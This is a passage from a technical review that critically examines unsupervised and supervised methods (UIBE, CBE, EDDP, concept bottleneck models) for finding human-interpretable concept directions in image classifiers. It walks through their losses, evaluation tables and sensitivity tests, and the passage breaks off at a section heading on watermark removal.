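where $c$ is a positive constant. After each round of training steps, this value becomes the new $m$. Suppose the activation loss is 1.0, its target is 0.8 and $c = 1$. Its effective weight is 0.2 in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, and it keeps growing until the loss reaches the target. If the loss falls to 0.7, the weight shrinks by 0.1 per round and can return to 0. The method thus finds a weight for each loss during training, and a loss that has comfortably met its target stops competing with the others.

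Someone still has to choose the targets, and the choice of margin target alone made a large difference on EfficientNet. If no basis can meet all the targets at once, the multipliers keep growing and training ends in a compromise, much as it does with fixed weights.

### Testing the new losses

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested these changes on ResNet18 with 448 detectors and on EfficientNet with 1,120. They left out the loss that ties directions to the network's predictions. The first row for each network shows UIBE trained with targets in place of weights. The second shows results with free directions but neither new loss.

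| Network and basis | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, orthogonal | 0.89 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet18, free | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 40.9 | 19.1 |
| ResNet18, free, focal sparsity | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 39.3 | 25.4 |
| ResNet18, free, both new losses | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| EfficientNet, orthogonal | 0.90 | 3.36 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 46.9 | 14.4 |
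| EfficientNet, free | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| EfficientNet, free, focal sparsity | 0.86 | 1.59 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| EfficientNet, free, both new losses | 0.85 | 1.57 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

On ResNet18, freeing the directions halved redundancy and raised precision from 0.71 to 0.88, but recall fell from 0.30 to 0.18. The directions seem to have improved a little, because average precision, which does not depend on thresholds, also rose from 0.47 to 0.54. Higher thresholds alone could explain the changes in precision and recall, since a detector that fires less often usually produces fewer false positives and misses more.

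The free basis nevertheless covered fewer concepts, with S2 falling from 26.4 to 19.1. The focal sparsity loss reversed most of this drop, and the excessively active classifier loss raised S2 to 29.0, about 10% above the orthogonal basis. On EfficientNet, the second loss contributed more than the first, and S2 ended 11% above the orthogonal basis. Better variety is the clearest benefit of the new losses, because coverage changed little and precision fell slightly on both networks.

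Redundancy rose when the focal sparsity loss replaced the original one, from 1.09 to 1.13 on ResNet18 and from 1.29 to 1.59 on EfficientNet. One would expect a loss that targets crowded patches to reduce redundancy. Its tolerance for patches with two detectors may partly explain the increase, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

Even with both new losses, S1 remained below its value for the orthogonal basis, by 13% on ResNet18 and 39% on EfficientNet. S2 keeps only the best detector for each name, so S1 minus S2 is the contribution of the duplicates. That contribution fell from 27.9 to 18.1 on ResNet18 and from 32.5 to 12.7 on EfficientNet, which accounts for the whole drop in S1. Someone who wants a broad vocabulary may accept this drop, but duplicates can be useful, because two "sky" detectors may find different kinds of sky.

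The size of these gains is uncertain because the standard deviations in the EDDP paper describe differences between detectors, not between training runs. A 10% rise in S2 could partly reflect chance. The experiment also never adds the excessively active classifier loss without the focal one, so it can't show whether that loss would have been enough by itself.

The EfficientNet results are also hard to reconcile. Recall rose from 0.17 to 0.22 and precision from 0.67 to 0.74, yet S1 fell sharply. If all three scores used the same patches, the new precision and recall would imply an IoU of about 0.20, but the reported mean IoU is only 0.03. Precision and recall come from classifying patches, whereas IoU compares enlarged masks with labelled pixels, which may explain some of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, the higher recall on EfficientNet is weak evidence that free directions find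 more of each concept.

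## How well the concepts match human labels

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their bases with the natural basis, two standard factorisation methods and detectors trained on labels. These comparisons test whether sparsity yields more recognisable concepts than other ways of choosing directions. The ablations can't test this because they compare versions of the same method.

### UIBE against the natural basis

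In the CBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues scored UIBE and the natural basis on three networks. The ResNet50 in this comparison recognises actions in short videos, so its concept dataset adds action labels to Broden's. As before, S1 minus S2 is the contribution of duplicates.

| Network | Basis | S1 | S2 | S1 minus S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Natural | 35.52 | 18.26 | 17.26 |
| ResNet18 | UIBE | 60.93 | 28.39 | 32.54 |
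| VGG16 | Natural | 34.72 | 11.86 | 22.86 |
| VGG16 | UIBE | 47.58 | 11.69 | 35.89 |
| ResNet50 | Natural | 90.82 | 16.24 | 74.58 |
| ResNet50 | UIBE | 124.73 | 18.47 | 106.26 |

UIBE has a much higher S1 on all three networks. Its S2 is 55% higher on ResNet18, but only 14% higher on ResNet50 and 1% lower on VGG16. Duplicates account for 60% of the S1 gain on ResNet18, 93% on ResNet50 and all of it on VGG16. On ResNet50 and VGG16, UIBE mostly added more detectors for the same names and did little to widen the range of concepts.

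The deficit on VGG16 is too small to matter, because details of the evaluation alone can shift a score by almost 3%. The natural basis involves no training, yet its S2 on ResNet18 is 18.26 in the CBE paper and 18.74 in the EDDP paper.

The ResNet50 result is probably the best guide to what a user without labels could expect, because those runs reused the loss weights found by the label-based search on ResNet18.

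S2 also does not show which concepts a basis detects. Although the ResNet50 network's task is to recognise actions, only 140 UIBE detectors detect actions with an IoU above 0.04, compared with 336 channels of the natural basis. Texture detectors increase from 357 to 665, and UIBE's 99 colour detectors share only three labels.

### Several detectors for one label

In the UIBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their method with the 660 supervised detectors from Interpretable Basis Decomposition. These cover only objects and parts, so the researchers renamed the 512 UIBE detectors using the same two kinds of label.

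UIBE had a higher S1 than the supervised detectors on both ResNet18 and VGG16, but a much lower S2, especially on ResNet18. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that UIBE's higher S1 reveals a limitation of the supervised method, which assumes that each concept has a single direction, while UIBE can give one concept several.

S1 is weak evidence for that idea, because even the natural basis scored higher than the supervised detectors on VGG16. Ten detectors all named "sky", each with an IoU of 0.2, give an S1 of 2.0. Ten supervised detectors for different concepts, one with an IoU of 0.4 and nine with 0.05, give only 0.85. The supervised method must assign a detector to every label, including rare and difficult ones, whereas an unsupervised basis can have many detectors for the same easy labels. A better test is whether detectors with the same name find different patches, which the EDDP paper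 examines.

### EDDP on five networks

Doumanoglou and colleagues tested EDDP on the last convolutional layer of the same ResNet18 and ResNet50, and of three networks trained on ImageNet (EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and VGG16). For each network they learned bases of three sizes, with the number of directions equal to 75%, 87.5% and 100% of the number of channels.

Besides PCA and the natural basis, the comparison includes non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of directions, with both weights and directions non-negative. NMF can't be used on EfficientNet, whose activations can be negative. With as many directions as channels, NMF returns the natural basis. The next table shows these full-size bases, with EDDP in its unconstrained variant.

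| Network | Basis | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | Average precision | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Natural | 0.49 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 34.6 | 18.7 |
| ResNet18 | PCA | 0.77 | 10.05 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| ResNet18 | EDDP | 0.86 | 1.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 52.5 | 37.8 |
| EfficientNet | Natural | 0.51 | 5.44 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
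| EfficientNet | PCA | 0.68 | 26.71 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 48.0 | 3.1 |
| EfficientNet | EDDP | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 40.4 | 19.1 |
| Inception-v3 | Natural | 0.63 | 10.29 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 84.6 | 14.3 |
| Inception-v3 | PCA | 0.71 | 42.35 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 69.9 | 4.2 |
| Inception-v3 | EDDP | 0.86 | 2.36 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 170.8 | 32.1 |
| VGG16 | Natural | 0.58 | 2.12 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 30.6 | 10.3 |
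| VGG16 | PCA | 0.69 | 9.62 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 30.3 | 3.5 |
| VGG16 | EDDP | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| ResNet50 | Natural | 0.50 | 11.18 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 90.4 | 16.6 |
| ResNet50 | PCA | 0.76 | 43.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 74.3 | 3.6 |
| ResNet50 | EDDP | 0.86 | 3.15 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 209.2 | 33.0 |

On four of the networks, EDDP's S2 is two to three times that of the natural basis. This is the strongest result in the comparison because duplicates can't inflate S2. EDDP also has clearly higher precision on these networks. The different thresholds can't explain the whole lead in precision, since EDDP also has higher average precision. Thresholds still affect average precision somewhat, because each detector was named using a thresholded mask.

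VGG16 was the exception: EDDP's S2 was only 8% higher than the natural basis's, and its precision was 0.61, compared with 0.58. NMF had slightly higher precision than EDDP with 448 directions (0.62 against 0.59) and a slightly higher S2 with 384 (9.70 against 9.39). On the other three networks where NMF could run, EDDP did much better. For example, with seven-eighths as many directions as channels on Inception-v3, EDDP had a precision of 0.86 and NMF had 0.60.

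UIBE also did not improve S2 on VGG16, and the supervised detectors had a smaller S2 advantage there than on ResNet18. One possible explanation for all three results is that VGG16's last layer separates fewer of Broden's concepts, leaving fewer for any method to find.

On EfficientNet, PCA has a higher S1 than EDDP (48.0 against 40.4), but duplicates make up 94% of PCA's score. The mean IoU is only about 0.04 for PCA and 0.03 for EDDP, so S1 on this network is mostly the sum of many very poor matches.

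The size of the basis may matter a lot. On Inception-v3, the constrained variant of EDDP had a precision of 0.89 and an S1 of 174.0 with 1,792 directions. With 2,048 directions, precision fell to 0.75 and S1 to 92.7. Without repeated runs, we cannot tell whether the extra directions caused the drop or one run went badly.

Earlier methods based on PCA and NMF usually analyse images of one class at a time. Doumanoglou and colleagues ran every method on the whole dataset, so their comparison doesn't show how the earlier methods would do in the setting they were designed for.

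### Low recall: thresholds or directions?

Even where EDDP does best, it misses most of the labelled patches. Its recall in the table is between 0.18 and 0.31, not far above the natural basis's. Doumanoglou and colleagues investigated this on ResNet18 by training supervised detectors for the same labels as EDDP's detectors. They then made two modified versions of EDDP. One merges all detectors with the same name into a single detector that fires whenever any of them does. The other uses the label-based thresholds described earlier in the discussion of ranking metrics. These thresholds maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

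| Detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 54.7 |
| EDDP (constrained variant) | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 37.0 |
| EDDP, same names merged | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 30.8 |
| EDDP, new thresholds | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | not reported |

The new thresholds raise F1 from 0.29 to 0.49 out of a possible 0.68, which closes about half of the gap. So EDDP's original thresholds are much too strict if the aim is to find every patch with a given label. But the gap in average precision, 0.47 against 0.77, doesn't change, so the directions themselves match the labels less well than supervised directions do.

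Low average precision doesn't necessarily make a learned direction bad. For example, if a detector responds only to cloudy skies and Broden's closest label is "sky", it will rank clear skies too low and lose average precision. A supervised detector avoids this because it is trained on the label itself.

Some of the low recall follows from the sparsity objective, which favours one detector per patch even when several labels are correct. Splitting a concept among detectors lowers average recall further. The supervised scores imply about 270 distinct labels, so EDDP's 512 detectors average 1.9 per label. If labels were equally common, each patch had three, and exactly one detector fired correctly on each patch, average recall would be about $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{270}{512} \approx 0.18$, close to the measured 0.20. This estimate is crude, but it shows that recall this low needn't mean that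 training failed.

Merging detectors that share a name raises average recall from 0.20 to 0.35. Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that these detectors cover different patches, but the average could rise even if they didn't, because merging changes it from an average over detectors to an average over names. Suppose five "sky" detectors all find the same 10% of sky patches, and one "wheel" detector finds 40% of wheel patches. Merging raises average recall from 0.15 over the six detectors to 0.25 over the two names without finding any new patches.

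The drop in S2 from 37.0 to 30.8 is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. S2 already uses the best detector for each name, so the merged detectors are worse overall than the best single ones. For many names, the additional detectors must add more wrong area than right area. Some probably detect something else and share a name only because Broden has no closer label.

The supervised comparison includes only labels that had been assigned to EDDP's detectors. This favors EDDP, because concepts that it missed altogether don't count against it.

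### What the labels can and can't measure

All these scores depend on Broden's labels, and the EDDP paper acknowledges that missing labels may put unsupervised methods at a disadvantage. If annotators had labelled only half of the wheels, a perfect wheel detector would have a precision of 0.5. Supervised detectors are affected less because they learn from labels with similar gaps.

Of the 407 EDDP detectors on ResNet18 that pass the cut-off of 0.04, 236 are named after scenes. Broden applies a scene label to the whole image, so a detector that responds only to stoves could be named "kitchen", with high precision but low recall. The name would then describe the image rather than what the detector responds to. This matters most for a network trained to recognise scenes, since a scene detector may largely repeat the network's own classes.

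Counting the detectors that pass the cut-off hides large differences, because an IoU of 0.05 and an IoU of 0.30 count equally once both have passed. On ResNet18, 439 channels of the natural basis pass, compared with 423 UIBE detectors, and each basis covers 201 distinct names. UIBE is no better by these counts, although its S2 is 55% higher. S2 is the better summary, but it favours concepts that fill large regions. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each position of a 7-by-7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. A detector that finds an object of 16 by 16 pixels but marks the whole square has an IoU of only 0.25.

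The CBE paper adds a third score, the *basis impurity score*, meant to penalise detectors that also match other labels. It computes the IoU of every detector with every concept, then takes the root-mean-square distance from an ideal table that has 1 for each detector's own label and 0 elsewhere. On ResNet18, UIBE scores 0.0259 and the natural basis 0.0272 (lower is better). But because nearly all the ideal entries are 0, a basis that never fires would score $1/\sqrt{1197} \approx 0.0289$ with 1,197 concepts, which is hardly worse. Estimating the score from each basis's mean IoU alone gives 0.0255 and 0.0269, so the impurity score adds very little to S1.

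Another approach avoids labels. For each detector, the EDDP paper takes the 100 images on which the detector is most confident and crops each one to the area where the detector fires. It then passes the crops through CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and averages the distance between the resulting embeddings. A low average means the crops have similar embeddings, which suggests the detector responds to one kind of content.

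EDDP scores best on this measure even on VGG16, where precision was nearly tied. It scores 6.95 there, against 7.50 for the natural basis and 7.87 for PCA (lower is better). Some of EDDP's detectors may therefore respond consistently to things that Broden doesn't name. But the paper gives no score for random crops, so it is hard to tell how coherent a basis with a score of 6.95 is. The measure also covers only the most confident detections, so it can't reveal mistakes near the threshold. It can also rank bases differently from precision. On ResNet18, the orthogonal basis from the loss ablations scored better than the free one (6.44 against 6.57) despite much lower precision.

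Doumanoglou and colleagues use Broden's annotations and CLIP as substitutes for human judgement of EDDP's detectors. No people rated the detectors, so the results don't show whether people would accept the detectors' names.

### Sparse explanations with the wrong concepts

Other work tests more directly whether sparsity produces correct concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* scores an image on a list of named concepts, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Many versions use only a few concepts per image so a person can read the explanation. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) checked whether those concepts were present in the image.

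The evaluation used two datasets in which every image has concept labels. CUB has 11,780 images of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, such as a black wing. SUN has 14,340 images of 700 kinds of scene with 102 attributes. The concept scores came either from a predictor trained on these labels or from CLIP, which compared each image with the name of each concept.

Learned gates then switched off most of the concepts for each image. Panousis and Marcos trained the gates to classify well while keeping few concepts active, using three sparsity penalties. Precision here is the share of active concepts that annotators had marked as present. The table shows results for the larger of two CLIP models, with gates that treat each concept as a random on-off switch.

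| Dataset | Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Inactive concepts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP | 76.4% | 95.6% | 0.182 |
| CUB | Trained predictor | 77.5% | 96.6% | 0.538 |
| SUN | CLIP | 62.0% | 71.8% | 0.131 |
| SUN | Trained predictor | 56.4% | 87.4% | 0.345 |

On the bird pictures, the two models have almost the same accuracy and sparsity, but one has three times the precision of the other. The CLIP version uses about 14 concepts per picture, and only two or three are correct. The paper's two example birds have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.09. The study's most accurate model (83.2%) uses about 51 concepts per picture, with a precision of 0.153.

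Within each method, precision generally rose as fewer concepts stayed active, but sparsity couldn't make up for poor concept scores. CLIP was close to guessing on the bird attributes, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a picture with the attribute above one without it) of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger. The EDDP paper uses the smaller model to judge its detectors. Comparing two crops is a different task from matching a picture with a word, but these scores are a reason to doubt that CLIP's distances capture fine details such as wing colour.

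Panousis and Marcos also show why ordinary accuracy, which counts correct "absent" answers, is misleading for concept labels. By this measure, the two bird models in the table get 87.1% and 90.2% of the labels right, but a model that called every attribute absent would get about 91% on the two example birds.

The precision of 0.18 isn't comparable with EDDP's 0.8. EDDP names each detector after training, using the Broden concept that fits best, while a bottleneck model has to use each concept under a name fixed in advance. The bottleneck gates also learn from class labels, which UIBE doesn't use to train its detectors. The study is therefore evidence about sparsity in general, and only indirect evidence about the entropy penalty.

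Panousis and Marcos define *Clarity* as the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, so a low value on any one of them pulls the score down. They chose each model's threshold to maximise Clarity, so a badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain the low precision.

They then showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had probably classified the image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and almost as strongly with precision alone (0.94). The correlation was 0.63 for sparsity and −0.47 for accuracy, and neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values imply only eight models, too few to establish that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula did not change the correlation with trust.

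## Whether the network uses the concepts

ResNet18's last convolutional layer can encode many concepts that detectors identify accurately but that don't affect the network's predictions. The network averages that layer's patch embeddings into one vector of 512 numbers, and a linear layer turns the vector into scores (logits) for 365 kinds of scene. Only the differences between the scores affect the probabilities, so at most 364 dimensions of the feature space can affect the predictions, leaving at least 148 that can't.

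UIBE's losses depend only on the embeddings, so they don't measure whether the network uses the concepts. If someone replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers, UIBE would still learn the same basis. Finding out whether predictions depend on a direction requires the rest of the network, either during training or in a test afterwards.

### Removing concepts until the prediction becomes uncertain

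CBE adds a term, the *CNN classifier loss*, that involves the rest of the network. The idea is that if "tree", "person" and "bench" lead the network to classify a picture as a park, then removing all three from the embeddings should leave the network unsure.

For each patch, the method computes how far the embedding lies beyond each detector's boundary, $d_{p,i} = w_i \cdot x_p - b_i$, and moves it back:

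$$x'_p = x_p - \sum_i \sigma(5\,d_{p,i})\,d_{p,i}\,w_i.$$

The sigmoid works as a switch. If the embedding lies 2 units beyond the boundary for "tree", the factor $\sigma(10)$ is almost exactly 1, and the embedding moves back 2 units to the boundary. If it lies 1 unit short of the boundary for "bench", the factor is 0.007 and almost nothing happens. The upper part of the network, $f^+$, then classifies the altered representation $X'$, and the loss is the negative entropy of the class probabilities:

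$$\mathcal{L}^{cc} = -\mathbb{E}\big[H(f^+(X'))\big].$$

Minimising it favours directions whose removal spreads the probability over many classes.

Doumanoglou and colleagues report that CBE's S2 score exceeded UIBE's by 45.8% on ResNet50, 11.6% on ResNet18 and 2.9% on VGG16, though the paper's scores imply 11.1% for ResNet18 and 3.6% for VGG16. On ResNet50, S2 rose by 8.5 points and S1 by only 7.0, so the gain came from new concept names rather than duplicates. On VGG16, the automatic search gave the classifier loss the lowest available weight, 0.05, which suggests that the loss helped very little there.

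The kinds of concept detected changed more than the scores did. On ResNet50, which recognises actions, the number of action detectors rose from 140 to 1,082, while the number of texture detectors fell from 665 to 37. On ResNet18, the number of scene detectors rose from 117 to 258, and the number of object detectors fell from 248 to 174.

This shift suits the networks' tasks, but it could also have a more trivial explanation. Moving along the final layer's weight vector for "kitchen" is an effective way to change the probability of "kitchen". A basis made of such vectors would achieve a low loss, and many of the vectors would be labeled with scene names, but the basis would reveal little beyond the list of classes. FLINT's attributes failed in a similar way.

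The loss also measures only the combined effect of removing the concepts. If removing "tree" and "bench" is enough to confuse the network, a detector for an irrelevant texture on the same patches adds no penalty. Because the CBE paper scores its bases only against human labels, it doesn't show that CBE's directions influence predictions more than UIBE's do.

### Reading a concept and writing it

CBE removes a concept by moving the embedding along the direction that the detector uses to find it, but detecting a concept and editing it in the embedding generally require different directions.

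The standard explanation models an embedding as $x = \alpha s + \beta d$, where $\alpha$ is the amount of the concept (the *signal*) and $\beta$ is the amount of something unrelated (the *distractor*). The network represents the concept along the encoding direction $s$. To read $\alpha$ without interference, a detector needs a decoding direction $w$ with $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$.

Suppose the concept is "sky" and the distractor is brightness, with $s = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$. The decoding direction is then $w = (1, -0.75)$, about 37 degrees from $s$.

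| Patch | Sky $\alpha$ | Brightness $\beta$ | Embedding | Reading along $s$ | Reading along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim sky | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Bright wall | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 |

Reading along $s$ ranks the wall above the sky because the result also depends on brightness. Writing along $w$, by adding it to an embedding, raises the amount of sky by 1.56 but also lowers the brightness by 0.94. An experiment that pushed embeddings along $w$ could therefore attribute to "sky" an effect that came from brightness. $s$ and $w$ point in the same direction only when the signal and the distractor are at right angles.

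To learn both directions for every concept, Doumanoglou and colleagues extend the model in the EDDP paper to many concepts and distractors. The extended model is $x_p = S\alpha_p + D\beta_p + c$, where the columns of $S$ are the encoding directions, the columns of $D$ are the distractors, and $c$ is a constant offset.

### Estimating the encoding direction

With a reading $z_i = w_i \cdot x$ for each patch, a simple regression estimates the encoding direction:

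$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, z_i]}{\mathrm{var}[z_i]}.$$

This works if the concept's signal varies independently of everything else in the embedding. Mutually exclusive concepts don't vary independently, since a patch with a lot of "car" tends to have little "tree". The estimate for "car" then includes some of the "tree" direction with a negative sign.

The error can be large. In the synthetic data of the EDDP paper, each patch shows one of three concepts, with a signal between 2.75 and 5 for the concept present and between 0 and 2.25 for the others. Even with perfect readings, the formula gives $s_1 - 0.4\,s_2 - 0.4\,s_3$ for the first concept. This vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.79 with the true direction.

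Doumanoglou and colleagues correct this by using only patches on which the detector fires. Among patches of cars, "tree" is always absent, so any remaining "tree" signal no longer depends on whether a car is present. They call the resulting estimate a *signal vector*. The correction works for mutually exclusive concepts, but not for concepts that vary together within the selected patches. If the most car-like patches also contain the most road, the signal vector for "car" will still include some "road".

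Signal vectors also depend on accurate readings. The *filter-signal orthogonality loss* therefore asks each decoding direction to ignore the other concepts' encoding directions:

$$\mathcal{L}^{fso} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[\big((1-\delta_{ij})\,\bar{w}_i \cdot \bar{s}_j\big)^2\big]},$$

where the bars mark vectors scaled to length 1, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is roughly the typical cosine between mismatched directions. It settled near 0.02 in training and was often near 0.1 when the researchers left it out, which they considered not far from orthogonal.

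Small leaks add up in a large basis. If 448 concepts have signals that vary independently and by equal amounts, leaks of 0.1 with random signs would combine to a standard deviation about $0.1\sqrt{447} \approx 2.1$ times that of one signal. Leaks of 0.02 would combine to about 0.42 times. The loss also can't prevent distractors from affecting the readings, because EDDP doesn't estimate the distractors.

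### Aligning two kinds of uncertainty

EDDP replaces CBE's classifier loss with *uncertainty region alignment*. CBE moves an embedding only for concepts that a detector has found, whereas EDDP moves it to the boundary of every detector at once, whether or not the concept was present, and then requires an uncertain prediction.

The reason for the change is that a concept's absence can also be evidence. When Doumanoglou and colleagues broke down ResNet18's prediction for a picture of a baseball field, the absence of "train" and "forest road" supported the prediction. CBE would leave those confident negatives unchanged but require an uncertain output.

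Many points may lie on all the boundaries, and EDDP has two ways to choose one. The unconstrained variant (EDDP-U) takes the point closest to the original embedding:

$$x'_p = x_p - (W^T)^{+}(W^T x_p - b),$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that need not be square. The constrained variant (EDDP-C) moves only along signal vectors:

$$x'_p = x_p - \hat{S}\,(W^T\hat{S})^{+}(W^T x_p - b).$$

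In the sky example, a patch with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 5$ has the embedding (5, 4). If the detector's boundary is at a reading of 1, the unconstrained step ends at (4.36, 4.48), which lowers the sky signal to 1 but raises the brightness to 5.6. The constrained step ends at (4, 4), which lowers the signal to 1 and leaves the brightness unchanged. The constrained variant therefore removes the concept more cleanly, as long as the signal vectors are right.

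In training, Doumanoglou and colleagues got better results by moving embeddings only a random 10% to 50% of the way to the point where all the detectors are undecided. A detector with a logit of 4 would still have a logit of at least 2 after such a step, and a confidence of at least 0.88. Training therefore never evaluates the loss at the undecided point. The loss rewards directions along which even a partial step makes the prediction less certain, which is closer to CBE's idea than the loss's name suggests.

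Adding the unconstrained loss to the other EDDP losses improved agreement with labels. S2 rose from 29.0 to 32.1 on ResNet18, from 16.0 to 16.5 on EfficientNet and from 30.8 to 34.2 on ResNet50. The researchers also report better interpretability metrics than with CBE's loss in three of four cases, with relative improvements of up to 22.56%.

### Known directions and dream images

Synthetic data allow a direct check because the experimenter knows the true directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues generated 3,000 images from three concepts and two distractors, each image with two patches in an 8-dimensional space. A small network learned to classify the images with 96.3% accuracy. EDDP found detectors with an IoU of 1.0 for all three concepts, and signal vectors that matched the true encoding directions.

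Without the orthogonality loss, the detectors still had an IoU of 1.0, but the error in reading the signals rose from 0.06 to 0.31 and the signal vectors became less accurate. So a detector can be a perfect yes-or-no classifier even when its encoding direction is wrong.

The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show that they hold in real networks, because the data came from the model that EDDP assumes, with the right number of concepts and a clear gap between "present" and "absent". The researchers also ruled out PCA, NMF and k-means clustering by argument, without running them.

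For real networks, where the true directions are unknown, they devised a test based on *Deep Dream*, a technique that alters an image's pixels to increase a chosen activation:

1. Take 10 images on which a detector is very confident.
2. Alter the pixels over 40 steps to raise the detector's reading where it found the concept.
3. Record the patch embeddings there every five steps.
4. Fit a line through them, which gives the *dreaming direction*.
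5. Compare the line with the signal vector.

The researchers did this for 100 randomly chosen concepts each on ResNet18 and EfficientNet. About 90% of the cosine similarities were above 0.7, far higher than chance would produce, since random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Signal vectors that also used patches without the concept matched noticeably worse, which supports the correction for exclusive concepts.

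A similarity of 0.7 still corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. Comparing the embedding shifts with the signal vectors of other concepts would also help, since dreaming may increase many activations at once and so move all embeddings in a partly shared direction. More importantly, the test covers only the layers below the one under study. It shows that changing the picture to contain more of a concept moves the embedding roughly along the signal vector, but it doesn't show that the layers above respond to this change.

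### Pushing along a direction

Doumanoglou and colleagues test the layers above with RCAV, an existing sensitivity test. It adds a fixed multiple of a signal vector to every patch embedding of an image and checks whether the probability of a class rises or falls. If the probability rises on 90 images out of 100 and falls on 10, the sensitivity is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The influence reported for a whole basis is the average absolute value of this score over all directions and classes.

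| Network | Natural basis | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that interpretability and influence are somewhat negatively correlated, based on results like those on ResNet18, where the most precise basis has the least influence. They suggest that less interpretable directions mix several concepts and so affect many classes, whereas a recognisable concept affects only a few, so its average influence is lower.

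This explanation doesn't fit the metric. RCAV uses only the sign of each change in probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If a push raises only the "kitchen" logit, "kitchen" becomes more probable on every image and the other 364 classes become less probable. All 365 sensitivities are then 1 or −1, so a perfectly targeted direction would have an influence of 1, the maximum, and come first.

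A concept has low influence only if it makes a class more probable on some images and less probable on others. This could happen if "stove" raises the score for "kitchen" a little and the score for "restaurant kitchen" a lot. "Kitchen" would then become more probable on pictures of bedrooms but less probable on pictures of restaurant kitchens. Concepts that several similar classes share may have low influence for this reason, though nobody has tested this.

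The evidence for a general trade-off is also weak. Outside ResNet18, the differences are between 0.00 and 0.05, and on VGG16 they are reversed, with EDDP having more influence than the natural basis and PCA, and slightly higher precision. Doumanoglou and colleagues note this exception but don't explain it. The influence score ignores magnitude, so a direction with an influence of 0.95 may still change predictions very little.

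A second measure counts the directions and direction-class pairs whose sensitivity is statistically significant compared with 100 noise directions. The researchers obtained these noise directions by shuffling each detector's labels. The next table gives the number of significant directions, then the number of significant pairs.

| Network | Directions tested | No alignment loss | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
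|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 291 / 2,104 | 264 / 1,565 | 304 / 1,692 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 93 / 216 | 107 / 243 | 673 / 1,484 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 370 / 548 | 393 / 570 | 1,353 / 3,913 |

EDDP-C has a far larger number of significant directions than EDDP-U on EfficientNet and ResNet50. It also uses the orthogonality loss, which EDDP-U does not. When both variants used that loss on ResNet50, EDDP-C no longer had the advantage, so more accurate signal vectors may explain much of its gain on that network.

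On ResNet18, the three bases have between 1,565 and 2,104 significant pairs of directions and classes, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0000003. If the p-value is the share of the 100 noise directions that score at least as high, a pair can pass only by scoring higher than all 100. A direction no different from noise would do so about once in 101 tries, which gives up to about 1,600 significant pairs for 448 directions and 365 classes.

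A similar problem affects the comparison with supervised directions. For each label, Doumanoglou and colleagues computed an encoding direction from the difference between average embeddings with and without the concept. This direction significantly outscored EDDP's signal vectors of the same name in 34% of cases. The researchers took a figure below 50% to mean that the supervised directions have less influence. But to pass the test, a direction again had to beat every signal vector with its name, and EDDP has 1.9 of these per name on average. An equally influential direction would beat two signal vectors a third of the time, so 34% is about what one would expect if there were no difference.

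### Removing a watermark

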